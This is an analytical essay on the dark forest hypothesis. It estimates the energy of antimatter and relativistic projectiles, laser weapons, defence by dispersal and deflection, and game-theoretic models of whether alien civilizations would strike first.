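Every kind of charged particle has an antiparticle with the same mass and the opposite charge. When the two meet, they annihilate, and their whole mass turns into energy. One kilogram of antimatter destroys one kilogram of ordinary matter and releases

2 kg × c² ≈ 1.8 × 10^17 J,

or 43 megatons of TNT, close to the yield of the largest hydrogen bomb anyone has tested. No other fuel comes near this. Fusion turns less than 1% of its fuel's mass into energy.

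A global catastrophe would take about 2.2 tonnes of antimatter, and an explosion with the energy of the Chicxulub impact would take about 2,200 tonnes. Breaking up the Earth would take more than 10^15 kilograms, nearly the mass of a 10-kilometre asteroid. The real amounts would be somewhat larger, because neutrinos would carry some of the energy straight through the planet. According to Semyonov's *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020), a proton and an antiproton annihilate into about five short-lived particles called pions. Three of the five are charged and decay partly into neutrinos.

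### A ship that is also a bomb

An ideal antimatter rocket would be a photon rocket, and would burn about 3,400 tonnes of fuel, half of it antimatter, to bring a 1,000-tonne ship to 0.9c. This would release 3 × 10^23 J, three quarters of the energy of the Chicxulub impact. Most of that energy would leave with the exhaust over the years of acceleration. The remaining 1.2 × 10^23 J would be the ship's kinetic energy, which it would release all at once if it hit a planet.

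A ship designed to carry settlers is more dangerous, because it carries fuel for braking at its destination. The same 1,000 tonnes would cruise with another 3,400 tonnes of fuel on board. If the ship never braked, it would hit with 5 × 10^23 J of kinetic energy, and the annihilating fuel would add 3 × 10^23 J. The total is twice the energy of the Chicxulub impact.

Real antimatter engines would need even more fuel. No known material reflects the gamma rays an ideal rocket would have to direct backwards, so Semyonov also considers a magnetic nozzle that pushes on the charged pions. At most 62% of the fuel's mass ends up in those pions, and a tenth or more of them leak forwards into the ship. According to Semyonov's rocket equation, the 1,000-tonne ship would need about 11,700 tonnes of fuel to reach 0.9c even without the leak. That fuel would hold more than twice the energy of the Chicxulub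 impact, though at launch it would mainly endanger the people who made it.

The exhaust itself is a poor weapon at long range because, without a mirror, its gamma rays spread out. Light pushes so weakly that each newton of thrust takes 300 megawatts, so a 1,000-tonne ship accelerating at one metre per second squared needs at least 3 × 10^14 watts, about fifteen times humanity's power consumption. (Semyonov's figure for the pion rocket, 2 × 10^14 watts, is slightly below this minimum, so it must be a rough estimate.) But from a million kilometres away, a beam that spread over a twelfth of the sky would put only about one part in 8,000 of its power on the Earth, millions of times less than sunlight delivers.

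The argument fails at low speeds. The same 1,000 tonnes at 0.01c carries only 4.5 × 10^18 J, about a gigaton of TNT, or a ninetieth of Sagan and Ostro's threshold for a global catastrophe. The ship would also need only about 40 kilograms of antimatter if annihilation just heated ordinary propellant and the designers chose the most efficient exhaust speed.

The ship's mass matters as much as its speed. A 1,000-tonne ship reaches the threshold for a global catastrophe at about 0.09c, but would have to travel at 0.98c to match the energy of the Chicxulub impact. The 450-tonne payload of the Daedalus design, at 0.12c, would fall slightly short of the catastrophe threshold.

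High speed also endangers the traveller. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* considers ships travelling at γ = 10,000. A 100-kilogram object in the path of such a ship would hit it with about 10^23 J. At 0.9c, the same object would still hit with the energy of nearly three gigatons of TNT. Accelerating sideways at one Earth gravity, the γ = 10,000 ship could move less than 50,000 kilometres off its course in a year, so anyone who knew that course could lay obstacles across it. A civilization living on such ships would have reason to fear planets with ordinary rockets, and therefore a motive to hide or strike first.

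### How much antimatter anyone has made

Antimatter occurs naturally only as scattered particles, so a civilization has to make it, and gets back at most the energy it puts in. The main producer on Earth is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. According to CERN's *Making antimatter*, the laboratory's accelerators fire protons at a metal target, and about four collisions in a million produce an antiproton. CERN has made less than 10 nanograms of antimatter in its history, enough to run a 60-watt bulb for four hours. Even if the accelerators did nothing else, they could make only about a nanogram a year.

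The current facility delivers about 400 million antiprotons an hour, and experiments capture about a tenth of them, according to CERN's *Antimatter*. Running nonstop for a year, the facility would deliver about six trillionths of a gram, equivalent to about 500 joules.

Storage is at least as hard. Antiprotons repel one another, so traps need strong fields to hold them together, and the largest traps hold about a billion. The rest energy of the antiparticles in such a trap cannot exceed the energy of the magnetic field in the same space. At 10 tesla, this limits a cubic metre to less than half a microgram, and a kilogram would need more than two cubic kilometres.

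Neutral antimatter avoids the repulsion. A team at CERN collected more than 15,000 antihydrogen atoms in under seven hours during its 2023–24 run, after finding a way to make them eight times faster (CERN, 2025). CERN estimates that present technology could store up to 100,000. In March 2026 another team drove 92 antiprotons around the site by truck for half an hour, then kept them in the same trap for more than a month, according to PRISMA++'s *Antiproton storage and transport records achieved* (2026). These advances help physicists who want to measure single particles, but a bomb would need something like a large block of frozen antihydrogen that never touched its container.

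In 2009 the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California judged an antimatter rocket or bomb to be "utterly implausible" with current or foreseeable technology (Berkeley Lab (2009)). That is fair for humanity but applies much less to an older civilization, because most of the obstacles are not laws of nature. The physical minimum for making a kilogram of antimatter is 1.8 × 10^17 J, since each antiparticle is created together with an ordinary particle. CERN estimates that it uses about a billion times the energy contained in the antimatter's mass, and elsewhere says that only a ten-billionth of the energy is recovered. Much of the energy is lost at the target, where the proton beam uses about 3.5 million times the minimum energy for each antiproton it creates. CERN built the target for research, and nobody has yet built a plant for making antimatter fuel.

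The 1,700 tonnes of antimatter in the example would therefore take at least 3 × 10^23 J to make, or 500 years of humanity's present energy supply. A Type I civilization, which has one planet's energy, could make it in five weeks with a perfect process but would need about 50 million years at CERN's efficiency. A Type II civilization, which has a star's energy, would need only about five days at CERN's efficiency.

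An attacker does not need antimatter, however. A launcher that stays at home can accelerate a ship to the same speed, and the ship will hit just as hard.

### Projectiles without warheads

A relativistic projectile is any object that does its damage by hitting at a large fraction of the speed of light. It needs no explosive, because at 0.94c each kilogram of it already carries 43 megatons, as much as a kilogram of antimatter releases. At 0.87c, a 150-gram baseball would carry about 3 megatons. (Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015), in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, give 36, which is more than ten times too high.)

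The mass an attacker needs falls steeply with speed:

| Speed | Mass that matches a global catastrophe | Mass that matches Chicxulub | Width of an iron ball of the larger mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01c | 89,000 tonnes | 89 million tonnes | 280 metres |
| 0.1c | 880 tonnes | 880,000 tonnes | 60 metres |
| 0.5c | 29 tonnes | 29,000 tonnes | 19 metres |
| 0.9c | 3.4 tonnes | 3,400 tonnes | 9 metres |

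These masses match only the energy. A small, very fast object might put more or less soot, dust and acid into the air than a slow rock with the same energy.

### Whether the projectile survives the trip

A fast projectile traveling between stars collides with thin gas and a little dust. World of Weird Things' *the weapon no one can see coming*, a blog post about a 100-kilogram slug at 0.99c, argues that the denser material inside a planetary system would vaporize anything faster than 0.1c, so a slug aimed at Earth would be destroyed by the outer edge of the Kuiper Belt.

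Published work on fast probes contradicts this. In *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues (2016) calculated the damage to a gram-scale craft travelling at 0.05c to 0.5c to Alpha Centauri, about four light-years away. Gas atoms mostly heat the front surface, which settles at about 258 K (−15 °C) at 0.2c in gas with one atom per cubic centimetre. Dust does more harm because each grain blasts out a tiny crater. At 0.2c these craters remove about half a millimetre of the surface on the way, or perhaps three times that, because the amount of matter along the route is uncertain. Hoang and colleagues recommend a needle-shaped craft shielded by one to three millimetres of graphite. A single grain wider than 15 micrometres could destroy the craft, but such grains are very rare.

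A weapon has to travel farther than the craft in their calculation, and probably faster. The calculation treats erosion as proportional to the energy of the dust the craft meets, so one can extrapolate it, with some risk of error, to a flight of 50 light-years through gas with 0.1 atoms per cubic centimetre, about the density near the Sun. The front would then lose about 2 millimetres at 0.1c, 6 centimetres at 0.5c and half a metre at 0.9c. If the surface radiates heat as fast as it absorbs it, its temperature would be about 740 K at 0.9c and 1,500 K at 0.99c, both below the melting point of iron.

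Losing half a metre would matter little to a ball 9 metres wide. The 3.4-tonne projectile in the table would be less than a metre wide as a ball, so an attacker would make it a long rod instead. The blog's slug would be an iron ball 29 centimetres wide, and over 50 light-years at 0.99c the dust would wear away more than two metres of iron. The slug would therefore disappear far out between the stars, not in the solar system, since the gas between the Kuiper Belt and the Earth adds up to tens of thousands of times less than the gas on the way to the Kuiper Belt. The blog's fallback, a slug at 0.05c, would survive easily, but it would carry about 2.7 megatons instead of the 2.1 gigatons that the blog claims.

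*Pros and Cons of relativistic interstellar flight* (2018) warns that crossing a dense gas cloud at relativistic speed could be catastrophic. By the same arithmetic, a light-year of gas with 1,000 atoms per cubic centimetre would strip about 1.6 metres from a projectile at 0.2c and roughly 100 metres at 0.9c. There is no such cloud within 50 light-years of the Sun, but in some parts of the galaxy clouds would block many lines of fire.

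At very high speeds, background radiation left over from the Big Bang slows a moving object, but Yurtsever and Wilkinson found this drag negligible up to a Lorentz factor (γ) of 10, or 0.995c.

### Whether it hits

An iron projectile can survive the interstellar gas and still miss its target. Over 50 light-years, the 3,400-tonne ball at 0.9c would sweep up less than eight grams of gas. If 1% of the push from that gas acted sideways, the ball would arrive about 5,000 kilometres off course, nearly the Earth's radius. Uncertainty about where the planet will be in half a century is a larger source of error. The projectile therefore has to steer, which requires a telescope, a computer and an engine.

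Steering takes little fuel if the projectile can locate its target early enough. A telescope mirror a little over a metre wide can just resolve 10,000 kilometres from one light-day away. At 0.9c, the projectile would then have about 27 hours to correct an error of that size, which would take a change in speed of about 240 metres a second. A chemical rocket could do this by burning about 5% of the projectile's mass.

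Protecting the electronics is harder. Interstellar gas hits the front of a fast craft like a particle beam. *Radiation Effects from ISM and Cosmic Ray Particle Impacts on Relativistic Spacecraft* (Lubin, Cohen and Erlikhman, 2022) describes how the particles stop inside the front shield and produce X-rays there. Above 0.3c the gas is effectively hard radiation, according to *Radiation Hazard of Relativistic Interstellar Flight*. *Pros and Cons of relativistic interstellar flight* predicts that the gas would degrade the electronics of a gram-scale probe within hours.

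That pessimism is justified for a probe that weighs a few grams and can't carry much of a shield. The particles stop within a few millimetres of solid material at 0.2c, but at 0.9c they penetrate a metre or more. The electronics then have to sit behind several metres of metal, which a projectile of thousands of tonnes has anyway. The telescope still has to look forwards, perhaps using a mirror. None of this looks impossible, but a guided projectile that has to work after decades of irradiation is much more complicated than a slug, and so less likely to succeed than its energy alone would lead one to expect.

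### Fast travellers and slow ones

Whether an attacker would do better with an asteroid or a fast projectile depends on how fast it can travel and how much mass it can send. An attacker that travels at only 0.01c can still redirect an asteroid, as long as it can stop. A relativistic projectile needs no machinery at the other end, but it has to be both fast and heavy. At 0.1c, an attacker with a 500-tonne probe would do far more damage by stopping and redirecting an asteroid than by ramming the planet. At 0.9c, ramming is quicker and needs no suitable asteroid. A fast replicator of a few grams could not hurt a planet by hitting it, but it could settle in the asteroid belt and build what it needed.

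Liu's attacker can't wait, so it needs a fast projectile, and launching one takes roughly as much energy as an ordinary voyage. Accelerating 1,000 tonnes to 0.9c takes 1.2 × 10^23 J, before any losses in the launcher. That is nearly 200 years of humanity's energy supply but two weeks of a Type I civilization's. A civilization that already makes such voyages could spare the energy for a strike, but one that explores with gram-scale probes, as humanity may soon do, does not gain a weapon from them.

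## Whether a target can defend itself or survive

A hit from a heavy enough projectile near the speed of light would end a civilization that lives on one planet, but whether it hits depends partly on what the target does. The fullest argument that a target could defend itself is *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025) by Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who notes that he is not a physicist. Millidge imagines a war between the Milky Way and the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, assuming that known physics holds and that each galaxy is controlled by a Type III civilization with nothing useful left to invent. Millidge concludes that such a war would be defence-dominant, meaning that attacking would take far more resources than defending. An attacker could badly hurt a careless defender but would almost never wipe out a prepared one.

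Rob Wiblin based a 2026 podcast episode for 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, on this analysis. He expects each galaxy to stay with whoever settled it first, and contrasts this with the dark forest.

The dark forest hypothesis concerns much closer neighbours, perhaps tens or hundreds of light-years apart, and victims that may occupy only one planet. Millidge concedes that between neighbouring solar systems offence and defence are "much more finely balanced". How much of the argument still applies depends on the weapon.

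### Beams

A laser beam gives no warning, because it arrives as soon as any light that could reveal the attack. Millidge imagines collectors around the stars of a whole galaxy focusing a combined 10^35 watts on a spot a few hundred kilometres wide, which would blow the Earth apart in about two milliseconds.

Aiming is difficult because the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit anyway. But if a habitat in open space changed its speed by one metre a second just after giving off the light the attacker sees, it could be 160 billion kilometres from its expected position when the beam arrived, about a thousand times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

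Focusing the laser is also harder than Millidge thinks. The radius of a laser's spot is about 1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ width of the laser array. At an infrared wavelength of one micrometre, a spot 300 kilometres in radius in Andromeda needs an array about 100 million kilometres wide, whereas Millidge expected thousands of kilometres. *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, an anonymous critique of the essay, raises the same objection, but the width it gives is more than a hundred times too large for a spot of that size.

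From 100 light-years away, an array only 180 kilometres wide could put most of its light on a planet the size of Earth. With 1% of the Sun's output, it would deliver enough energy to boil the oceans in about a quarter of an hour, if the water absorbed all of it. The attacker would have to predict the planet's position 200 years ahead, and an error of one second in the length of the planet's year would grow to 6,000 kilometres, nearly the Earth's radius. That would take long and careful observation, but the planet could not move out of the way. A Type II civilization within a few hundred light-years therefore has a nearly perfect weapon against a single planet. A Type I civilization does not, because even using all its power it would add only a little over half to the sunlight falling on Earth, which would wreck the climate but leave people some time to act.

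Dodging still works at this range, though it takes more effort. A habitat that changed its speed by one metre a second would be at most about 6 million kilometres from its predicted position after 200 years. A Type II attacker could spread its star's entire output over that whole area and hit the habitat with 2,000 times the strength of sunlight on Earth. If the habitat could change its speed by 50 metres a second, the attacker would have to spread the same power over a much larger area, and the beam would be no stronger than sunlight on Earth. A chemical rocket could make that change by burning propellant equal to about 1% of the habitat's mass.

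### Projectiles and warning time

Because a relativistic projectile can steer, it can hit things that move. In exchange, it arrives after its own light. If a projectile starts from a distance d and travels at a fraction β of the speed of light, it takes d/(βc) to arrive and the light of its launch takes d/c, so the target's warning time is

(d/c)(1/β − 1).

| Speed | Warning if the target sees a launch 100 light-years away | Warning if it first sees the projectile one light-day away |
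|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 900 years | 9 days |
| 0.5c | 100 years | 1 day |
| 0.9c | 11 years | 2.7 hours |
| 0.99c | 1 year | 15 minutes |

A launch from Andromeda at 0.9c would give about 280,000 years of warning. Extremely fast objects would give almost none. In *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, light from a ship with a Lorentz factor of 10,000 arrives only 0.15 seconds before the ship after a year's flight.

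The middle column assumes the target sees the launch, but it may well not. Millidge expects a large civilization could hide launches among its other industry. The defenders would then have to notice the projectile itself. At 0.9c, the 3,400-tonne iron ball from the last section would glow from the heat of the gas it hits. Its motion towards the observer would make it look hotter and brighter, but by a rough calculation, even from one light-day away, it would still be several hundred million times fainter than the faintest star the naked eye can see. The best telescopes of 2026 could record it by observing the right patch of sky for hours. When its light arrived from that distance, the projectile would be less than three hours from impact.

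If the defenders do see the projectile, they only have to make it miss. This is Millidge's main point about projectiles, and it also applies to asteroids. A laser can push the projectile slightly sideways and blind its sensors so that it cannot correct its course.

When the defenders see the ball at one light-day, it has already covered nine tenths of that distance. Laser light fired immediately would reach it with about 1.4 hours to go. Pushing it aside by the Earth's radius in that time with light pressure alone would take roughly 10^15 watts and 6 × 10^18 joules. That power is about 60 times humanity's consumption but only 1% of a Type I civilization's, and the energy is less than a fifty-thousandth of what the attacker put into the projectile. To cancel the push with a chemical rocket, the projectile would have to burn about 70% of its mass. *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS* objects that deflection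 would take a lot of energy, about 10^20 joules for a million-tonne projectile, but at 0.9c that projectile would carry a million times as much energy.

So the defender still has an energy advantage at short range, but it is hard to use. A laser on the planet would push the projectile almost straight backwards, so the defenders need stations well off to the side. Deflecting a projectile that has the same impact energy but travels at 0.99c takes nearly 100 times the power, which is all the power a Type I civilization has. The attacker can also send many projectiles at once, or one that breaks up late in its flight, as Millidge expects a sensible attacker to do. Humanity has no such lasers or stations, and no civilization in its first century of radio is likely to have them.

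### Fleets that have to brake

Invaders have to slow down, and a braking rocket points its bright exhaust at the target. Millidge estimates that an intergalactic fleet would brake this way for thousands of years. A magnetic sail avoids carrying fuel for braking, but it heats the gas it drags against, which also glows. On arrival, the invaders face an enemy with all its industry nearby, while their own supplies are millions of years away. Millidge therefore sees a role for invaders only late in a war, when self-copying probes might settle unnoticed in regions ruined by earlier attacks and build beam weapons at close range.

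How well this protects a target between stars depends on whether anyone is looking. A 500-tonne probe that brakes from a tenth of light speed over one year has to shed about 2 × 10^20 joules, an average of 7 trillion watts, and it starts braking about 3,000 times as far away as the Sun. If all that energy became visible light, the probe would at first be near the detection limit of today's best sky surveys, and it would brighten as it approached. Astronomers might notice it in 2026 but could not have in 1926. A machine that arrived before its victims had telescopes, as in the berserker version, would not need to hide its braking.

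### Dispersal and second strikes

Millidge argues that a defender could make attacks largely ineffective, mainly by no longer living in places an enemy can predict. The civilization would draw the hydrogen out of its stars and share it among billions of habitats, each with enough fuel for billions of years and each occasionally changing its orbit at random. It would keep spare factories cold and dark, scatter its sensors, and perhaps spread clouds of dust along the likely approaches to damage projectiles and make them visible.

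A few refuges can change an attacker's odds. If each strike independently has a 90% chance of working, the chance of destroying all eight refuges is 43%. That is below the 45% at which striking stops being the safer choice in the earlier example with a base threat of 0.1. If each strike has a 99% chance of working, it takes 80 refuges to get below 45%. The attacker can fire more shots at each refuge, but this takes proportionally more resources, and it can only aim at the refuges it knows about. Each refuge must be able to survive without the others, which is much harder to achieve than a base on Mars.

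Dispersal has disadvantages in peacetime too. Scattered habitats use energy less efficiently than collectors around a star, and Millidge points out that the largest and fastest minds need to be compact, since signals inside them travel no faster than light. A civilization that expected no trouble might not disperse. The difficulty for Liu is that if everyone reasons as his hunters do, they all have an excellent reason to disperse as early as possible, and the more of them that do, the less often a first strike works.

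A defender who survives can strike back, and Gwern Branwen's *Colder Wars* suggests two ways. A fleet could wait in deep space, listening to its home system's broadcasts, and set off to retaliate if the broadcasts stopped. Or a civilization could keep sending heavy bodies towards a rival on courses that just miss, and steer them into the rival after an attack. Survivors of a relativistic projectile would know better where to retaliate than survivors of an asteroid, because the projectile's path points roughly back to where it started.

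The threat of a second strike deters only an attacker that knows about it in advance. A hidden fleet could retaliate but would not save its builders, and telling a neighbour about the fleet would reveal that its builders exist. Deterrence also fails against an attacker that is dispersed and expects to survive retaliation.

Distance gives survivors time to scatter, which is more useful to them than revenge. If an attacker 100 light-years away strikes at 0.9c, it sees the result 100 years after the impact, and a second strike aimed using what it saw takes another 111 years to arrive, which gives the survivors 211 years in total. Millidge expects attackers to avoid this delay by firing repeated waves without waiting to see the result, but then the strike cost, K, must include every wave.

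### The case for the attacker

Branwen reaches the opposite conclusion from Millidge, that pre-emptive strikes in space are "nigh-guaranteed". Branwen argues that a first strike was tempting in the early Cold War because nuclear weapons could hit everywhere at once, did enormous damage, could not be stopped, and left little time to react. Branwen thinks all of this is truer in space. An attacker can come from any direction, including far above or below the plane of the planets' orbits, so there is no frontier to fortify. The Kuiper Belt alone has an estimated 70,000 bodies more than 100 kilometres wide, and the defenders would have to watch them all.

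Branwen agrees with Millidge that defenders have the advantage against fleets. Defenders can see ships from very far away, dig in hundreds of metres underground and use oceans to absorb heat, and a network of telescopes with one very large laser would beat any plausible fleet. Branwen and Millidge disagree about large guided bodies. Branwen's extreme case, a moon launched from another star at close to the speed of light, takes too much energy to be realistic. Accelerating Neptune's moon Triton to 0.9c would take the Sun's entire output for about 200,000 years. A well-equipped defender has some chance of deflecting the smaller bodies that an attacker could really use.

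Branwen mostly describes an attack on people who live on one planet and aren't expecting it. Millidge would not dispute that case, and warns that anyone with enough power could snipe at planets and stars without warning. Wiblin calls humanity's present position "maximally vulnerable". Branwen's and Millidge's arguments conflict much less than their conclusions suggest, because Millidge assumes a defender that has had ages to prepare and is as strong as its attacker. *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS* calls the assumption of equal strength circular. That is too harsh for a war between galaxies, but the objection matters for Liu's argument, in which the hunter fires because its victim is still weak.

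Another objection is that some weapons might make dispersal useless. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, sorts dangers by how large a civilization they could end. Asteroids and nuclear wars threaten one planet. Interstellar lasers might destroy a whole planetary system, but a civilization spread across enough stars could survive them. Dispersal does not protect it from a danger that spreads by itself, such as a self-copying probe that builds lasers wherever it goes and fires at every planet with signs of technology. Stone is certain that such probes are possible and estimates a 75% chance that, once released, they would end a galactic civilization.

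Another example is vacuum decay. If empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state, a violent enough event could start a bubble of different physics that would grow at the speed of light and tear apart all matter in its path. Stone gives this a 50% chance of being possible and has no doubt that it would be fatal. All these figures are guesses, as Stone acknowledges.

Stone argues that destruction has always been easier than defence. Countries took thousands of years to build, and nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. But a country can't move, and its enemies' missiles are half an hour away, so it lacks the protection of distance and dispersal. Vacuum decay would overcome both, but the bubble would also reach whoever started it. Liu's hunter kills to survive, so it has no use for such a weapon. Only someone who did not mind dying would use it, and Stone thinks the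 most likely motive is a wish to end suffering across the galaxy.

Self-copying probes are the more serious threat because their makers might survive them. A commenter on Stone's post argues that distributed backups make local damage temporary, and Stone answers that the damage would not stay local. Millidge expects a settled, watchful civilization to find and destroy the probes before they multiplied, while in an empty galaxy nothing would stop them. Whoever spreads first has the advantage, which supports the berserker version of the hypothesis but offers little support for Liu's.

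### How early a hunter has to strike

Strike success, q, therefore depends on the target. Against a civilization on one planet with no defences, it depends almost entirely on the attacker's engineering and could be high. Against a dispersed civilization, it is probably low whatever the attacker builds. An attacker has to strike before its target disperses, so the time dispersal takes limits how far away the attacker can be.

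Suppose that a civilization becomes visible when it starts using radio and needs T years from then to disperse. An attacker d light-years away sees it after d years, and a strike launched at once takes another d/β. The strike arrives in time only if

d < T/(1 + 1/β).

| Speed of the strike | Greatest distance if dispersal takes 300 years | Greatest distance if it takes 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
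| 0.01c | 3 light-years | 10 light-years |
| 0.1c | 27 light-years | 91 light-years |
| 0.5c | 100 light-years | 333 light-years |
| 0.9c | 142 light-years | 474 light-years |
| Light speed (a beam) | 150 light-years | 500 light-years |

Wiblin thinks that humanity could "almost certainly" have backups on random orbits around the solar system within 1,000 years. Having them within 300 years of the first radio, by the 2190s, is optimistic but doesn't require any new physics. A Type II attacker that spread its star's whole output over a disc as wide as Neptune's orbit would add only about 6 watts per square metre, less than a hundredth of the sunlight on Earth, so it would have to find each backup and aim at it.

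If dispersal takes three centuries, a strike from more than about 150 light-years away arrives too late, and for weapons travelling at a tenth of light speed the limit is 27 light-years. If dispersal takes a thousand years, a fast attacker can strike from several hundred light-years away. Either way, the attacker has to fire almost as soon as it detects anything. In the three-century case, spending fifty years checking that the signal is real or that its senders are dangerous cuts the range of a weapon travelling at 0.9c from 142 light-years to 118.

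The hunter doesn't know how long its victim will take to disperse either. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the civilization will have dispersed by the time a strike lands, a weapon that works 90% of the time against a single planet has a q of at most about 45%. The failures would also be the most dangerous kind, since a civilization that can spread across a planetary system can probably strike back.

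An attacker could avoid the problem by striking before its target develops radio. Life on Earth has been detectable from a distance for hundreds of millions of years, so a civilization that destroyed every planet where it saw life would have had all that time to attack. Almost none of the microbes and forests it killed would ever have threatened it, and Earth's survival so far is evidence that no nearby civilization has such a policy.

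## Whether a strike exposes the attacker to others

A first strike that leaves no survivors can still get the attacker killed if a third civilization sees it. Janne Korhonen's *MAD with Aliens* makes this objection by comparison with the Cold War. A civilization that destroys a harmless neighbour shows any witnesses that it is dangerous, and one of them may attack it in self-defence. The attacker can't rule this out by searching for witnesses first, because it may fail to detect them.

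Korhonen thinks advanced species are probably rare, so the most likely witnesses are colonies of the victim's species or of the attacker's own. The victim's colonies would be in contact with their home world and could warn others. The attacker's colonies might reason that a government willing to exterminate aliens could turn on them too, and that an avenger would not bother to distinguish between branches of the species.

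A witness might also be much closer to the victim than the attacker expects. Korhonen suggests that an advanced civilization worried about hostile neighbours could secretly watch over a young civilization, or build a decoy that imitates one, and wait to see who attacks. The attacker would have trouble recognizing the trap, just as a 16th-century raider who saw sails off a modern seaside resort might mistake the pleasure boats for the locals' best ships.

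### The chance of being punished

In Korhonen's model, an attacker escapes punishment only if it has identified everything it must destroy, its weapons hit those targets hard enough, the damage permanently ends the victim's ability to retaliate, and no other civilization is able and willing to strike it. Korhonen multiplies the four probabilities and subtracts the result from 1:

P(punished) = 1 − P(identified) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no witness acts)

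If an attacker is 95% sure of each of the four factors, its chance of being punished is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. If it is 90% sure of each, the chance is about 34%. To bring the chance down to 1%, it would have to be about 99.75% sure of each.

Korhonen compares this risk with what deters states on Earth. Analysts have treated the ability to destroy any ten cities as enough to deter the United States or Russia, and the ten largest American cities hold only about 8% of the country's population. If the threat of losing less than a tenth of its population is enough to deter a state, a 19% chance of losing a home planet should make most civilizations hesitate.

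The 95% figure is an illustration, and the formula counts every failure as punishment, even though survivors might be unable to retaliate or might prefer not to draw attention again. It also leaves out the danger of doing nothing. An attacker that thought its neighbour had a 40% chance of destroying it would accept a 19% risk of punishment. The first three factors, which concern only the victim, produce a 14% chance of punishment, so witnesses add just over four percentage points in this example.

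How much other civilizations add to the attacker's risk depends on how many there are. Korhonen treats the galaxy as a disc 100,000 light-years across and 1,000 thick. A million civilizations spread evenly through it would be about 200 light-years apart, a figure that Korhonen calls highly optimistic. Suppose a hunter's weapons travel at 0.9c and its victims disperse within 300 years of their first radio transmissions. At that density, the hunter has one or two civilizations in range, while about 67 are close enough to see the strike within 500 years. So if civilizations are close enough together for a hunter to reach a victim in time, many others are also close enough to see the strike.

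Most of those witnesses are too far away to do much. One that is 500 light-years from the attacker learns of the strike after about five centuries, and its response takes at least another five centuries to arrive. By then the attacker may have dispersed. The only witnesses that matter are the one or two that are about as close as the victims.

In Ou's *Dark Forest Theory*, each extra third party that may see a strike lowers the attacker's payoff. Suppose a civilization's strikes work 90% of the time and its neighbour is 30% likely to attack. In the two-player game, the civilization has a 27% chance of being destroyed if it waits and a 9% chance if it strikes. If each bystander independently has a 1% chance of seeing the strike, tracing it and destroying the attacker, 22 bystanders are enough to make striking as dangerous as waiting. In Ou's second simulation, non-hostile civilizations struck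 14% of those they found when a strike had a 60% chance of revealing the attacker to everyone else, compared with 36% at the usual settings.

It is less clear why a witness would act at all. A witness that fires at the attacker exposes itself to further witnesses, so the risk that restrains the first attacker should restrain the witness too. Korhonen admits this risk but considers it different in kind, because the witness would be acting against a proven killer whose capabilities it has seen, while the first attacker knew little about its target. That is a reason to fear the killer, but a witness may still prefer to stay quiet if it believes it is hidden.

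Korhonen's better argument concerns who would want to strike in the first place. A civilization spread over many star systems has little to fear from a young neighbour and so gains little by killing it. The civilizations with most reason to be afraid are those confined to a single system, and they are also the ones a single witness could destroy. (This doesn't cover attackers with other motives. Korhonen allows that some species might regard exterminating "inferior" ones as a sacred duty.)

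### Two arguments for restraint

*The Dark Forest Rule* (2015), an article by Chao Yu, accepts Liu's picture of the forest and his advice to hide, but not his advice to strike. Yu argues that a civilization that discovers another can't rule out that more advanced ones will notice its attack. If a hunter shoots a child, "other high-level hunters may search for the shooter". Yu's revised rule is to use concealment to avoid unknown risks, and he considers it safest to reduce contact with the outside without trying to observe or eliminate anyone.

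The advice against observing makes sense for probes, which others might trace back to their senders, but makes little sense for telescopes, which reveal nothing about the observer. Yu's rule also makes the silence harder to explain, because civilizations that followed it would not stop a bolder one from spreading.

The other argument is that finding a neighbour is itself reassuring. *Saved by the Dark Forest* (Jebari and Asker, 2024) uses it to answer the two-player trap that Jebari had earlier described with Olsson-Yaouzis. If civilizations were very rare, we would be unlikely to find one nearby, so finding one suggests that there are many we haven't seen. Since none of them has attacked us, something probably prevents them. If we and the neighbour both reason this way, neither expects an attack or has a reason to strike first.

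The first step, inferring many civilizations from one nearby, is sound. Suppose we thought the galaxy equally likely to hold a hundred civilizations or a million, scattered at random. Finding a neighbour within 50 light-years would then make a million nearly 10,000 times as likely as a hundred. The inference is weaker if civilizations come in clusters, as Korhonen's offshoots would, because the neighbour might belong to a small local cluster in an otherwise empty galaxy.

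The second step is much weaker. Humans have used radio for about 130 years, so a civilization that detected our first signals and immediately fired a weapon travelling at 0.9c could have hit us by now only if it were within about 62 light-years. Even with a million civilizations in the galaxy, there is only about a 12% chance that one is that close. We can therefore infer very little from our survival about civilizations that attack when they detect radio. Earth has had life for much longer, which is better evidence against neighbours that destroy any life they detect. That evidence is limited, though, because observers can exist only on planets that nobody has destroyed.

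Jebari and Asker don't say what the mechanism is. If it is the fear of witnesses, it would no longer protect a civilization that struck first.

### When nobody knows the full list of neighbours

Dam formalizes the worry about unseen civilizations as a theorem. Ten of the sixteen treatments Dam compares assume that everyone who can act is known. No civilization can be certain of that across interstellar space, because there may be others it has not detected. Dam calls this an open roster.

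Dam begins with a civilization that has located a neighbour and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. The civilization wants to survive as long as possible. Time passes in steps, each long enough for a reply from a nearby civilization to arrive. Dam judges a course of action by the expected number of steps the civilization survives to begin.

It first works out the best course if no unseen civilization acts. In Dam's example, the neighbour is a known aggressor that will attack in every step after the first. Each of its attacks kills with probability 99%, each strike against it succeeds with probability 90%, and the civilization has a 10% chance per step of dying from some other cause. Over the first step and two later ones, the civilization can expect to be alive for 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, a difference of 0.72 steps.

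Next comes the worst that unseen parties could do to that answer. They might destroy the aggressor themselves at the start, then kill the civilization if it has struck and protect it if it has not. In that case holding back is better by almost 0.9 steps. Let w be the probability of this worst case, and suppose that otherwise nobody unseen acts. Striking is still better on average as long as

(1 − w) × 0.722 > w × 0.9,

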